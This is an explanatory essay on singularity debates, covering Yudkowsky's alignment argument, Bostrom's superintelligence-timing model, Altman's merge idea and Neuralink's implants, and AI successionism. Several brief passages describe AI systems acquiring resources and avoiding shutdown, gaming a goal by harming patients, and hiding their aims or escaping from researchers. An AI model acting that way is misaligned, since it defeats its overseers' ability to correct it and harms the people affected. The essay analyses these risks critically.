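Yudkowsky and his co-founders set up the institute in July 2000 to build the AI themselves. Within about eight months he had begun to worry that a mind could be extremely intelligent without being kind. In the April 2001 revision of the *Principles*, he recalled having once been sure that a superintelligence would be "super-ethical". He still thought this was probably true, but no longer knew whether its ethics would look like kindness or love to a human being.

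*Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which he wrote for the institute, treats building a mind and making it benevolent as separate problems. They are separate because intelligence, here meaning skill at finding ways to reach an aim, can serve almost any aim. Suppose a hospital tells an AI system to shorten its waiting list. A mediocre system finds more surgeons, while a cleverer one notices that patients also leave the list when the forms are too difficult to fill in, or when they die. It may understand that the managers didn't want this, but understanding what people want doesn't make it want the same thing, so extra intelligence gives it more ways to shorten the list without giving it any new reason to care about the patients.

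Almost any aim gives a system reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, so the system could be dangerous without malice. Someone has to give a superintelligence good aims before it becomes too powerful to correct. If they don't know how, reaching superintelligence sooner makes things worse.

An AI's programmers also have to decide which aims to give it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky suggested that the AI should pursue what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, wherever their wishes agreed. This would avoid permanently giving the AI the moral opinions of a few programmers. But nobody knows how to work out what eight billion better-informed people would want, or how much they would agree on.

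The argument shows that good aims are not automatic, which was enough to undermine Yudkowsky's case for haste. To conclude that good aims are very unlikely, you also need to believe that training gives systems aims their makers didn't intend, that tests won't reveal the problem in time, and that people won't get a second chance. He came to believe all of this. Many AI researchers doubt at least one part of it, often because they expect to find and correct mistakes in weaker systems first.

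### From building to banning

The institute shifted from building an AI to developing a theory of how to give one safe goals. In 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, after selling its old name and its annual conference to Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded.

The institute's warnings also helped to start the race it now opposes. People who hear that a machine could take over the world also learn how much power its owner might have. The founders of DeepMind met Peter Thiel, one of their first major investors, through the institute's 2010 conference. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do most kinds of mental work).

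MIRI announced in 2024 that it wanted to persuade the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued for this in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Bostrom (2026) writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that, under their proposal, nations would enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms.

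The younger Yudkowsky would have objected that rogue states would carry on in secret. The older Yudkowsky can partly answer this, because training a leading AI model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips and as much electricity as a town uses, which is hard to hide. But better algorithms reduce the hardware a secret project needs, which is presumably why the ban has to cover research as well. Research is much harder for inspectors to monitor than chips.

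Yudkowsky and Soares have not given up the original goal. Bostrom notes that they want a treaty of unlimited duration but still seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. They suggest first creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help humanity through the transition. This uses Vinge's idea of amplifying people as a safety measure. Those geniuses would have to be born and grow up. If the wait lasted thirty years and people kept dying at today's rate, about 1.9 billion would die.

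### Max More's brakes

Max More, who gave transhumanism its modern definition, doubts that there is a singularity of this kind to hasten or ban. 33rd Square's *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012) quotes him describing it as a point where the curves become vertical and change becomes infinitely fast in a finite time. In 1998, More challenged Vinge's claims about timing, as Hanson mentions in the exchange that Finney and colleagues collected.

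More expects economic, social, organisational and psychological "brakes" to turn the explosion into a surge. A machine might design a better battery overnight, but a company would still have to raise the money, build a factory and find customers whose old batteries had worn out. He also questions whether human-level AI would lead to superintelligence straight away. He returned to the subject in 2025 with the essays "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" and "The Non-Singular Singularity" in his newsletter *Extropic Thoughts*.

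If More is right, transhumanists can't count on a machine soon doing all the work on ageing at once. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, he put very long life, superintelligence and the ability to reshape oneself among his most urgent concerns. People could work on all of these without waiting for a singularity. A surge would also give people more time than a singularity would to notice that they were losing influence and respond.

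The obstacles to adopting new technology are weakest inside AI companies, which can use a new model the day it is ready without persuading any customers. A company could therefore have a superintelligence while the rest of the economy was still adopting an older product. More's argument suggests that daily life would change slowly, but it gives less reason to think that nobody would build something dangerous.

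### Bostrom's sum

Bostrom, who did much to make people worry about superintelligence, has taken up Yudkowsky's old argument from the daily death toll. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, if future people count as much as present ones. In his 2026 paper, he considers only what would be best for people already alive. 170,000 of them die every day, and he compares their position to that of a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering a dangerous operation. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because a player who refuses to play is safe.

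Let p be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, L1 the years a person can expect to live if it succeeds, and L0 the years they can expect without it. Launching it now increases life expectancy if

(1 − p)·L1 > L0

Bostrom sets L0 at 40 years, roughly the average remaining life expectancy of people alive today. For L1, he supposes that medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which means a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. The gamble then increases life expectancy whenever p is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

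Nearly all of this tolerance for risk comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would fall to 33%. Length counts for so much that, even in Bostrom's version with a weight for quality of life, a 71% risk of extinction would be acceptable in exchange for 1,400 years that were each a tenth as good as a year now. By this measure, a future in which people were redundant, had no influence and were miserable about both could still count as a success.

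The sum also compares launching now with never launching, and so leaves out any safety gained by waiting. Bostrom adds this in a second model, in which safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. His solution amounts to a rule. Launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate afterwards, and r measures how fast the risk is falling. In the table below, the waits are Bostrom's and the second column follows from his formula.

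| Share of risk removed each year | Highest risk worth launching at | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | If it starts at 50% | If it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When safety work is slow, launching at a very high risk is better in Bostrom's model than a long wait. The result also depends on how people value their future years. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch at once. If people discount the future by 3% a year, it is best to wait 29 years. If life afterwards would also be twice as good, it is again best to launch at once, and if extra years also matter less to people who already have many, it is best to wait 4.4 years.

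A simplification in Bostrom's model makes delay look more harmful than it is. To give people an average of 40 more years of life, he assumes that 2.5% of them die each year, which would be about 205 million of the world's 8.2 billion people. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only 62 million a year, because most people alive today will die decades from now. With the real death rate, the highest acceptable risk in the 10% row falls from 19% to about 6%. The death rate will rise as today's population ages, but with a starting risk of 20%, the best wait is still closer to a decade than to eight months.

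### Who takes the gamble

Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations. At the start of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that deciding which timeline is best overall would mean considering other important factors too. This is a very large omission, because his calculation treats a 50% chance that everyone dies as exactly as bad as the certain death of a random half of humanity, although in the second case the survivors could rebuild and have children. The calculation gives no weight to the end of humanity beyond the deaths of individuals, though someone might object to human obsolescence for both reasons.

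Bostrom's comparison with surgery fails on consent, which he doesn't discuss. A heart patient decides for herself, but a company that launches a superintelligence decides for everyone else too. Bostrom recognises that interests conflict, and that people who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch. His averages understate this conflict. A healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate he assumes after a successful launch, so launching this year instead of next wouldn't improve her own chance of survival. A woman of ninety has perhaps a one-in-seven chance of dying within the year. If the risk from launching were falling by 10% a year, she would do best to launch even while it was above 50%. He suggests giving extra weight to people who are badly off, which favours an earlier launch, but the ninety-year-old would be risking the younger woman's life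 as well as her own.

People don't always judge by their own life expectancy. The mathematician Olle Häggström is 58 and so has more reason than most to hurry, but in *full speed ahead* he condemned Bostrom's paper as accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

"Accelerationism" fairly describes only part of what Bostrom recommends. He wants developers to move quickly until they have AGI, then pause briefly before deploying it widely, because researchers can learn most about safety by studying the actual system. Under one set of assumptions, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the next year, nearly halving in about sixteen months. Nobody has measured these rates. It would be best to pause before the system exists if it could hide its aims from researchers or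 escape while they are studying it.

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. A pause that comes too early could discredit later ones, and one with an exemption for national security could move the work into the military. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, so that progress resumed in a dangerous jump, or a temporary pause could become permanent. He is most comfortable with a leading company using up its lead on safety work, because such a pause ends when a rival catches up. But he puts current leads at only a few months, so such a pause would rarely last the year or two that is often best in his models.

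### Calls to slow down from inside the industry

Bostrom's paper soon reached the people running the race. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised it for his newsletter in *Import AI 445*. He described Bostrom as saying that superintelligence could be worth pursuing despite a "non-zero chance" of killing the species, which understates Bostrom's threshold of 97%.

Häggström had also accused Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of arguing for acceleration. In September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed and promised OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to the evaluators, while Elon Musk posted that "Dario is right".

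These calls object to the pace of development but not to its goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from the same month, still aimed for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and according to Reuters, Anthropic released a new model ten days after Amodei's essay. MIRI wants progress to stop until people know how to make superintelligence safe, whereas Amodei wants it to continue under closer supervision. His position is closer to Bostrom's, although Bostrom would save most of the caution for the final stage of development.

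Anthropic committed itself to only the first of Amodei's three steps. Evaluators might find a reason to slow down, but having them doesn't in itself slow anything. The other two steps depend on rivals and governments, and ETV Bharat reported that within days Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. Vinge had predicted this difficulty in his 1993 argument from competition.

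## Sam Altman's "The Merge" and the companies building brain implants

Sam Altman argued in 2017, much as Vinge had, that probably nobody could stop superhuman AI. He thought people should merge with the machines instead. He has since invested in Merge Labs, which works on connecting brains to computers. Elon Musk founded an older rival, Neuralink, which has put implants into the brains of more than thirty people.

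### Two species, one team

Altman, in *The Merge* (2017), wrote that people in Silicon Valley liked to guess when humans and machines would merge, and that most guesses fell between 2025 and 2075. People used to call this the singularity. Altman thought they had dropped the word partly because it suggests a single moment, whereas the merge looked gradual. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Superhuman AI will arrive unless people destroy themselves first.
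2. Humans and AI will then be like two species that both want to dominate the planet and beyond.
3. Only one can dominate, so they will come into conflict.
4. A merge would avoid this by putting everyone on one team whose members care about each other.

Altman guessed that if people don't find a way to merge, they will be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade into a side branch of evolution. A bootloader is a small program that loads the operating system when you switch on a computer, then hands over control and does nothing more until the next start.

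"The Merge" doesn't explain why an AI would want to dominate anything. Yudkowsky's point that gathering resources helps with almost any aim could explain it, but then the danger comes from the machine's aims, and joining people to a machine with bad aims doesn't improve those aims.

The last step is weak too. Humans are already one species, and they still fight wars with each other. A merge also wouldn't stop anyone from building an AI with no human part, and many people would refuse to join. Instead of two groups that might come into conflict, there would be three: merged humans, unmerged humans and AIs. Our ancestors went through something like a merge when they interbred with Neanderthals. The Neanderthals still died out, though about 2% of the DNA of people outside Africa comes from them.

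Hudson (2017) replied on his own blog that he doubted the merge was the singularity under a new name. He took the singularity to be the claim that machines will improve too fast for anyone to predict the future, while Altman's merge is about human intelligence speeding up, which "assumes the machines will want to bring us with them". He was also fairly sure that the merge had not begun.

Altman thought the merge had begun a few years earlier, because he defined it very loosely. It could mean plugging electrodes into our brains, or all of us becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". He wrote that phones already tell us what to do, social media feeds determine how we feel and search engines decide what we think. He didn't enjoy this, and wrote that he had become extremely addicted to the internet and was angry and unhappy more often. If this is an early merge, people seem to be losing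 influence to machines rather than keeping it.

He has also described a much more extreme version. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes him telling *The New Yorker* in 2016 that "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us" unless there is a merge, and that he would love to have his brain uploaded. Truthdig objects that this would be human extinction, a charge it also brings against Moravec. That may be true of uploading, but someone with an implant or a chatbot for a friend is as human as before. Altman's problem is that these milder versions wouldn't make anyone a match for a superintelligence, and uploading, which might, would leave no biological humans.

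### What the two founders say they want

Musk explained his interest in brain implants in similar terms. In February 2017 he told an audience in Dubai that a fast connection to the brain could create a symbiosis of human and machine intelligence, and might solve "the control problem and the usefulness problem". These are roughly what this report calls loss of influence and redundancy. He thought the difficulty was mostly bandwidth, or how fast information passes between a brain and a computer, and particularly how slowly humans output it.

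Neuralink's official mission is medical. When the first patient received an implant in January 2024, Fortune (2024) quoted Musk as saying that the first users would be people who had lost the use of their limbs. He asked readers to imagine Stephen Hawking communicating faster than a speed typist. The medical mission is compatible with the aim of putting implants in everyone, because a company with that aim has to start with patients who need them enough to accept brain surgery.

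On 1 May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wants to build "tools to augment and elevate people" and "not entities to replace them". The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* contrasts this with his statement that "entire classes of jobs will go away". The aim of building only tools is also hard to reconcile with his 2017 essay, which argues for merging with AI because it could compete with people to be the dominant species. If OpenAI builds only tools, people have no such rival to merge with. OpenAI's planned automated AI researcher also sounds more like a replacement for researchers than a tool for them.

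Musk used the word "bootloader" before Altman did. According to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, he tweeted in August 2014 that he hoped humans were not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence. On 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

Many people took this to mean that he now welcomes humanity's replacement. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, cites the AI critic Gary Marcus, who called it "terrifying", and Dean Ball of OpenAI, who understood Musk to mean that people are building a successor species. Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026) describes the post as AI successionism, the view that AI may rightly take humanity's place, which Musk once opposed in a quarrel with Google co-founder Larry Page. IBTimes UK's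 *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) offers a milder reading, in which Musk now presents an outcome he once warned about as a possible success but remains concerned about safety.

A future in which superintelligence spreads through the galaxy while people flourish on Earth would meet the condition in Musk's post, but so would one in which everybody is dead. His other statements give mixed evidence of what he wants. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in February that Musk would be content as long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent, and also warned that Musk often says things he knows to be false. On 1 December, Musk said he wanted a future in which humanity and AI both thrive, according to Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026). That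 counts against the darkest reading of his October post, although he said it after two months of criticism.

The bootloader metaphor fits humans becoming redundant and losing influence better than it fits human extinction. A bootloader stays on the disk after it starts the computer, but it no longer controls what the computer does.

### How an implant moves a cursor

Neuralink's implant is best known for letting paralysed people control a computer. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (2026) describes how surgeons place the implant in the skull and a robot inserts flexible threads of electrodes into the brain. The threads go into the motor cortex, which controls movement, and detect a brief change in voltage whenever a nearby neuron fires. The implant sends a record of this activity to a computer.

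The software has to learn what the firing means. The participant watches a cursor and tries to move a hand along with it, while the software notes which neurons speed up or slow down for each direction. It then uses these patterns to infer the intended movement from the firing. In a simple decoder, the cursor's speed to the right is

v = w₁(r₁ − b₁) + w₂(r₂ − b₂) + …

where r is how often a neuron is firing, b is its resting rate and w is a weight that the software has learned. Suppose one neuron rises from 20 spikes a second to 30 and has a weight of 0.5, while another falls from 15 to 10 and has a weight of −0.4. They contribute 5 and 2, so the cursor moves right at 7 centimetres a second. A second equation handles up and down.

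Newer decoders use neural networks trained on many brains. In *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder*, Collinger, Gaunt and colleagues (2025) trained one on 2,000 hours of recordings from more than 30 monkeys and humans, and it improved decoding on eight tasks. Neuralink is doing something similar with its participants' data, which had passed 50,000 hours by October. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* (2026) reports that the company moved a model from one participant to another with 99% of it unchanged, and the model still beat the second participant's existing decoder.

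Speech decoding works in much the same way. The participant tries to talk, and the software turns the resulting brain activity into likely sounds and then into likely words. In *A Cross-Species Neural Foundation Model for End-to-End Speech Decoding*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) connected a decoder to an audio language model and cut the share of wrong words from 24.69% with the previous method of this type to 10.22%. Language models help because they predict which sentences people are likely to say. Some of the information in the finished sentence therefore comes from the model rather than the patient, and it will be harder to tell how much as models get better at guessing.

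These implants don't read minds in the usual sense. Neuralink calls its product Telepathy, but The Debrief points out that it doesn't let patients read or send thoughts. It detects attempts to move or speak, so it picks up what patients are already trying to do or say.

### What the trials have found

Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026) estimated in October that about a hundred people worldwide had received an implanted brain–computer interface in a clinical trial. Neuralink had 21 participants in January and more than 30 by late November.

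The company reports good results for cursor control, which it measures with a game in which the player clicks whichever square of a grid lights up. Picking the right square out of 900 conveys log₂ 900, or about 9.8 bits, so a score of 10 bits a second means roughly one correct click a second. Able-bodied people using a mouse score 8 to 10. Several participants have reached that range, and Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that one, Nick, passed 10 in his first week and has used the system to feed himself with a robotic arm. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), participants have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining movements of ten fingers, each linked to a letter.

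University researchers have published the most detailed results on speech. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett et al., 2023) describes a system that decoded a patient's attempted speech at 62 words a minute, with about a quarter of the words wrong when using a 125,000-word vocabulary. *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Card et al., 2024) reports a system that got 97.5% of words right for a man with ALS, a disease that gradually destroys muscle control. He conversed at about 32 words a minute.

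Safety is harder to judge. Some of the threads in Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, pulled out of his brain after the operation. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reported that 10–15% of his electrodes were working. Tesla Mag reports that Neuralink then made changes that improved the signal in 18 of its next 20 participants, and that the company says its device has caused no serious adverse events. That is encouraging, but 21 people are too few to rule out a substantial risk. If the device seriously harmed 13% of recipients, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that none of the 21 would be seriously harmed.

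On 25 November Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that companies use to seek approval to sell a product. The trial is intended for people with ALS (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). Silverman notes that the regulator has not approved the implant itself, and that the company has not announced how many people will take part or for how long.

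Other announcements from 2026 are prototypes or plans. In a Neuralink trial called VOICE, a participant who cannot speak phoned his wife using synthetic speech. He can also direct an agent, based on Musk's chatbot Grok, that carries out tasks on a computer. This is the closest anyone has come to the merge Musk described, but Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) points out that Neuralink tested these features with one person and has published no figures for their speed or accuracy. IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability, Teases Blindsight Augment* covers a more powerful implant and a device to restore sight, which the company is still developing.

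Merge Labs has shown much less so far. The Debrief's *Altman’s Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race to Merge Human Minds* reported in August 2025 that the company was worth $850 million before it had fully launched. Infobae reports that Merge Labs raised $252 million in its first funding round, from Altman, OpenAI and others, and has not disclosed its intended medical or commercial uses. Two of its founders came from a non-profit that studied how to use ultrasound to read the brain. High-frequency sound bounces off moving red blood cells and shows where blood is flowing faster, which roughly tracks where neurons are active. The non-profit used this method to detect hearing-related signals in people with head injuries.

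Ultrasound could make implanted threads unnecessary, but it measures blood flow, which lags neural activity by a second or more. A fast talker says three words in that time. The method may therefore be very good at showing which regions are active but poor at transmitting sentences.

The blogger dataojitori (2026), in *The Merge is a Business Plan*, notes that Altman presents the merge as humanity's best hope while his company invests in a firm that would sell it. Musk is in the same position, with an AI company and an implant company. These interests are a reason to check carefully whether the product would solve the problem, though they don't make either man wrong.

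### Ten bits a second

Musk's case for implants assumes that a faster connection would let people keep up with AI. Zheng and Meister, in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), give a reason to doubt this. They estimate that people produce only about 10 bits of information a second, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A fast typist writes 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second if words average five characters. English is so predictable that each character carries about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Champion Rubik's cube solvers and video game players produce information at about the same rate.

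The table below shows several other rates on this scale. The language model's rate is for one copy, assumed to write 100 tokens a second (a token is a chunk of text, here about three-quarters of a word).

| Source of words | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Speech implant, Card and colleagues | 32 | 2.7 |
| Neuralink typing, best reported | 40 | 3.3 |
| Speech implant, Willett and colleagues | 62 | 5.2 |
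| Fast typist | 120 | 10 |
| Ordinary conversation | 160 | 13 |
| One copy of a language model | 4,500 | 375 |

A company can run many copies of the language model at once, and ten thousand of them would produce nearly four million bits a second. These numbers don't measure quality. A random-number generator can easily produce more bits per second than either the typist or the language model, while a jury's verdict of guilty or not guilty contains at most one bit.

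Implants have let paralysed people communicate at speeds that healthy people already reach. This is an enormous gain for someone who could barely communicate before, but it doesn't show that an implant would make anyone else faster. Zheng and Meister expect that it wouldn't, because they believe the limit is how fast people think rather than how fast their fingers move. They suggest that Musk could communicate just as fast by telephone.

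Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025), argue that the estimate leaves out much of what the brain does without conscious attention, such as the constant corrections that keep a body upright. They have a point about the brain as a whole, but a merged person would want to send intentions and ideas to the machine, and nobody has shown that people form these much faster than they can say them. In *Think Fast*, Paradromics claims a rate of over 200 bits a second for its implant, but that is the capacity of the device, and the extra capacity doesn't help someone who has only 10 bits a second to send.

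The same problem arises in the other direction. People read about 250 words a minute, so it would take you 18 minutes to read what one copy of the model wrote in one minute. Sending the text straight into your brain would bypass your eyes, but you would still have to understand it.

### Whether the human part would do anything

Suppose the implant works anyway and a person thinks together with a single copy of the model. The human part supplies less than 3% of the combined output by the figures above, and, as with Kurzweil's nanobots, its share falls every time the machine part improves. Eventually the human part might contribute nothing, which would make the person redundant despite the merger.

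A remark by Musk supports this objection. In July 2026 he told *The Economist* that AI would probably surpass the combined intelligence of all humans within about five years, and compared the gap with the one between people and chimpanzees. Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains what happens when AI outsmarts all of us* quotes him as saying, "It's hard to imagine that the chimpanzee would be in charge." Connecting the chimpanzee to a human brain, even with a very fast cable, seems unlikely to change that.

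A defender of merging can reply that the human part can still set the aims even if the machine does most of the thinking, just as a householder sets the temperature and the thermostat controls the boiler. Hyperdimensional's *I love those who do not know how to live* makes the related argument that it is hard to see how people will keep their collective grasp on the world without an "accelerated fusion of man and machine".

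This is a good reply to the claim that a small share of the output means a small share of the influence, but a much worse argument for brain implants. If setting the aims takes only a few bits, people can do it with a keyboard. If it takes thousands of bits a second, because someone has to specify and check everything the machine does, people can't supply that many even with an implant.

A merge could even make it harder for people to set the aims. Altman complained in 2017 that algorithms were shaping what he felt and wanted, and those algorithms could reach him only through a screen. A system that could send signals directly into his brain would have many more ways to do this. If the machine part can change what the human part wants, the human part only appears to be in control.

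Competition would also push merged people to leave more decisions to their machine parts. Suppose a merged engineer's machine part needs an hour to design a factory, plus ten minutes for each decision it leaves to her. With six such decisions, the job takes two hours, twice as long as an AI with no human part would need. With only one, it takes 70 minutes, and the rival's advantage is small. Merged people might therefore still make the occasional important decision, but an unmerged person who owned the same AI could make it just as well. Whether people keep control would then depend on who owns the machines and what the law allows, not on how closely anyone is wired to them.

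### Who could afford it

The Nation says billionaires would never let ordinary people join them in merging, and Truthdig says much the same. Neither gives evidence of a plan to exclude people, and companies usually want as many customers as they can get. Merging could still be out of reach for most people even if no one intends that.

Surgery doesn't get cheaper the way chips do. The world has roughly 50,000 neurosurgeons. If they all did nothing but put in two implants every working day, they would treat about 25 million people a year and need more than 300 years to reach everybody. Robots could speed this up, and a device that needs no operation would avoid the problem. Infobae reports that Will Biederman, who developed a chip that Neuralink later licensed, has started Bridge Neurotech to build a wearable ultrasound device, because "nobody really wants a hole in the head". But bone and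 skin weaken the signals that reach a sensor outside the skull, so people who accepted surgery might keep an advantage.

The price of the operation may matter less than depending on a company for part of one's mind afterwards. The company could raise the price, change the software or go out of business. Something like this has already happened to people with retinal implants. In *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported* (2022), Strickland and Harris describe the patients of Second Sight, whose implants gave blind people a crude form of vision. The company stopped making them in 2019 and nearly went bankrupt the following year, leaving more than 350 people with implants they could no longer count on anyone to repair.

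## The "Worthy Successor" symposium and the case for letting AI replace humanity

Altman and Musk proposed merging with machines so that people could continue to exist alongside them. In September 2025, a group met in New York to discuss whether AI should replace people instead. They discussed the "Worthy Successor", an AI so much better than humans that humans would want it to take over, even if humanity then died out. AI successionists think replacement could be a good outcome, while most writers on the singularity treat it as a disaster to avoid.

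### The meeting in New York

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher who runs the firm Emerj, organised the symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences and invited the guests himself. Sigal Samuel described the event in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). She could attend only if she quoted nobody but the keynote speakers by name. She reports that guests came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that directly shape the US government's AI policy.

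One speaker, former member of Congress Brad Carson, rejected the premise and said he wanted AI to be a tool that helps people flourish. Faggella called him brave and told him this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. Faggella argued that it would be silly to try to preserve the human species as it is, and the audience applauded loudly.

Afterwards, over drinks, Samuel heard several positions. A biologist wanted AI to work out how best to merge with people, and then to control its own evolution and ours. He expected only a select group of humans to survive. A researcher from a major AI company said it would be fine if no humans survived ("on the cosmic level, I'm okay with it"), because AI systems have learned from human writing and so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

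Preserving human writing is a weak form of survival. A library on the Moon would do the same if everyone died, and few people would find that much of a comfort. A serious case for succession has to depend on what the successor would do or experience, as Faggella's does.

Samuel concludes that successionism is no longer a fringe view. She cites the guest list and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who has named accelerationist thinkers among his "patron saints". Her evidence shows that influential people are interested in these ideas, but not how many of them would accept human extinction. Carson also attended, and someone can want faster technology without having thought about extinction.

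### A flame and a torch

Faggella compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that currently carries it. He thinks consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. In his view, it would be a mistake to care more about humanity than about consciousness if an AI could carry consciousness much further and have kinds of bliss and moral value that people can't imagine.

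You can accept this argument and still value human lives highly, because the argument depends on scale. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars. If a successor supported ten billion happy minds around each of them, there would be at least 100 billion times as many minds as on an Earth with ten billion people. Losing all of humanity looks like a small loss by comparison.

The argument gives a reason to create other minds, but almost no reason for humans to disappear. By the same arithmetic, a successor that left people one planet around one star would give up about a hundred-billionth of the total.

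Faggella told TechTarget that once there is AGI, humanity will probably "fade out" before long. He doubts that people will have much control over this, though they might arrange "a nice way of bowing out". If he is right, the choice is between better and worse successors, and even someone who hates the idea of succession has a reason to prefer a better one. Most of the case for stepping aside depends on this forecast and would fail if people could keep their planet.

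### What would make a successor worthy

Faggella defines a worthy successor as having "more capability, intelligence, ability to survive and (subsequently) moral value than all of humanity" (quoted in TechTarget). In his essays he emphasises that the successor must be conscious and able to keep developing new powers and new forms of value. He calls this second condition autopoiesis, a biologists' term for a living thing's capacity to produce and maintain itself. He also writes about "potentia", roughly the powers that let a thing persist and grow. David Shapiro, who used to hold a view like Faggella's, interprets potentia more mystically in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026), as something like the spark of life.

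The word "subsequently" in the definition leaves out a step, because capability and survival don't produce moral value on their own. If they did, a very hardy bacterium would have great moral value. Whether a successor could have greater value than people depends on what gives a being moral value. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel discusses several answers in *Superhuman Moral Standing*. If moral value depends on pleasure and pain, a machine capable of vastly more happiness than a human might deserve much greater weight. If it depends on the capacity for reason, and increases with that capacity, a vastly more rational being might also rank higher.

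Schwitzgebel notes that Kant did not rank beings by degrees of reason in this way. On a threshold view, anyone who can reason about their duties has full moral standing, and reasoning better does not increase it. A professor of ethics, for example, has no more right to live than her students. On this view, a superintelligence would be our moral equal, and no one would be obliged to die to make room for it.

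Faggella's comparison with "all of humanity" also allows a successor to qualify by numbers. Suppose a company builds a digital mind whose experiences are as good as an average person's, and runs nine billion copies. If value adds up, the copies together have more value than the world's 8.2 billion people, although no single copy has more than the average person. The requirement for new powers might exclude them, but then a successor's worthiness would depend on that requirement rather than on the amount of value.

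The blogger Scott Alexander sets different conditions. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, he says he would be more willing to accept AI successors if they were conscious, were clearly many distinct individuals, and had art, science, philosophy and curiosity. He notes that any machine with a goal would study physics because physics is useful, but might have no reason to make music. A single enormous mind that felt constant bliss could satisfy Faggella's conditions and fail two of Alexander's.

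### Page's charge of speciesism

The best-known argument about succession took place at Musk's birthday party in 2015. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* cites the physicist Max Tegmark, who recalled in his book *Life 3.0* that Google co-founder Larry Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Musk worried that digital minds would destroy everything people care about. Page accused him of being a speciesist, someone who treats a life form as inferior just because it is made of silicon instead of carbon. Musk has since said this dispute was one reason he helped found OpenAI.

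The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer argued that equal interests deserve equal weight, whoever has them. If a kick hurts a dog as much as it hurts a child, it is just as bad for the dog, and the dog's species doesn't change that. Page's charge is powerful for the same reason. If a digital mind really suffered, it would be hard to explain why the material it is made of should matter.

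The principle of equal consideration protects digital minds from mistreatment, but it doesn't require humans to make way for them. Singer wanted people to stop eating pigs, but he never suggested that humans should give up control to them. The principle also protects humans from AI systems that would prefer a world without them. Page's case for succession therefore needed a further claim. According to Tegmark, Page thought the outcome was almost certain to be good if people let digital minds be free. This is a prediction about how such minds would behave, and Yudkowsky's argument that intelligence can serve almost any aim counts against it.

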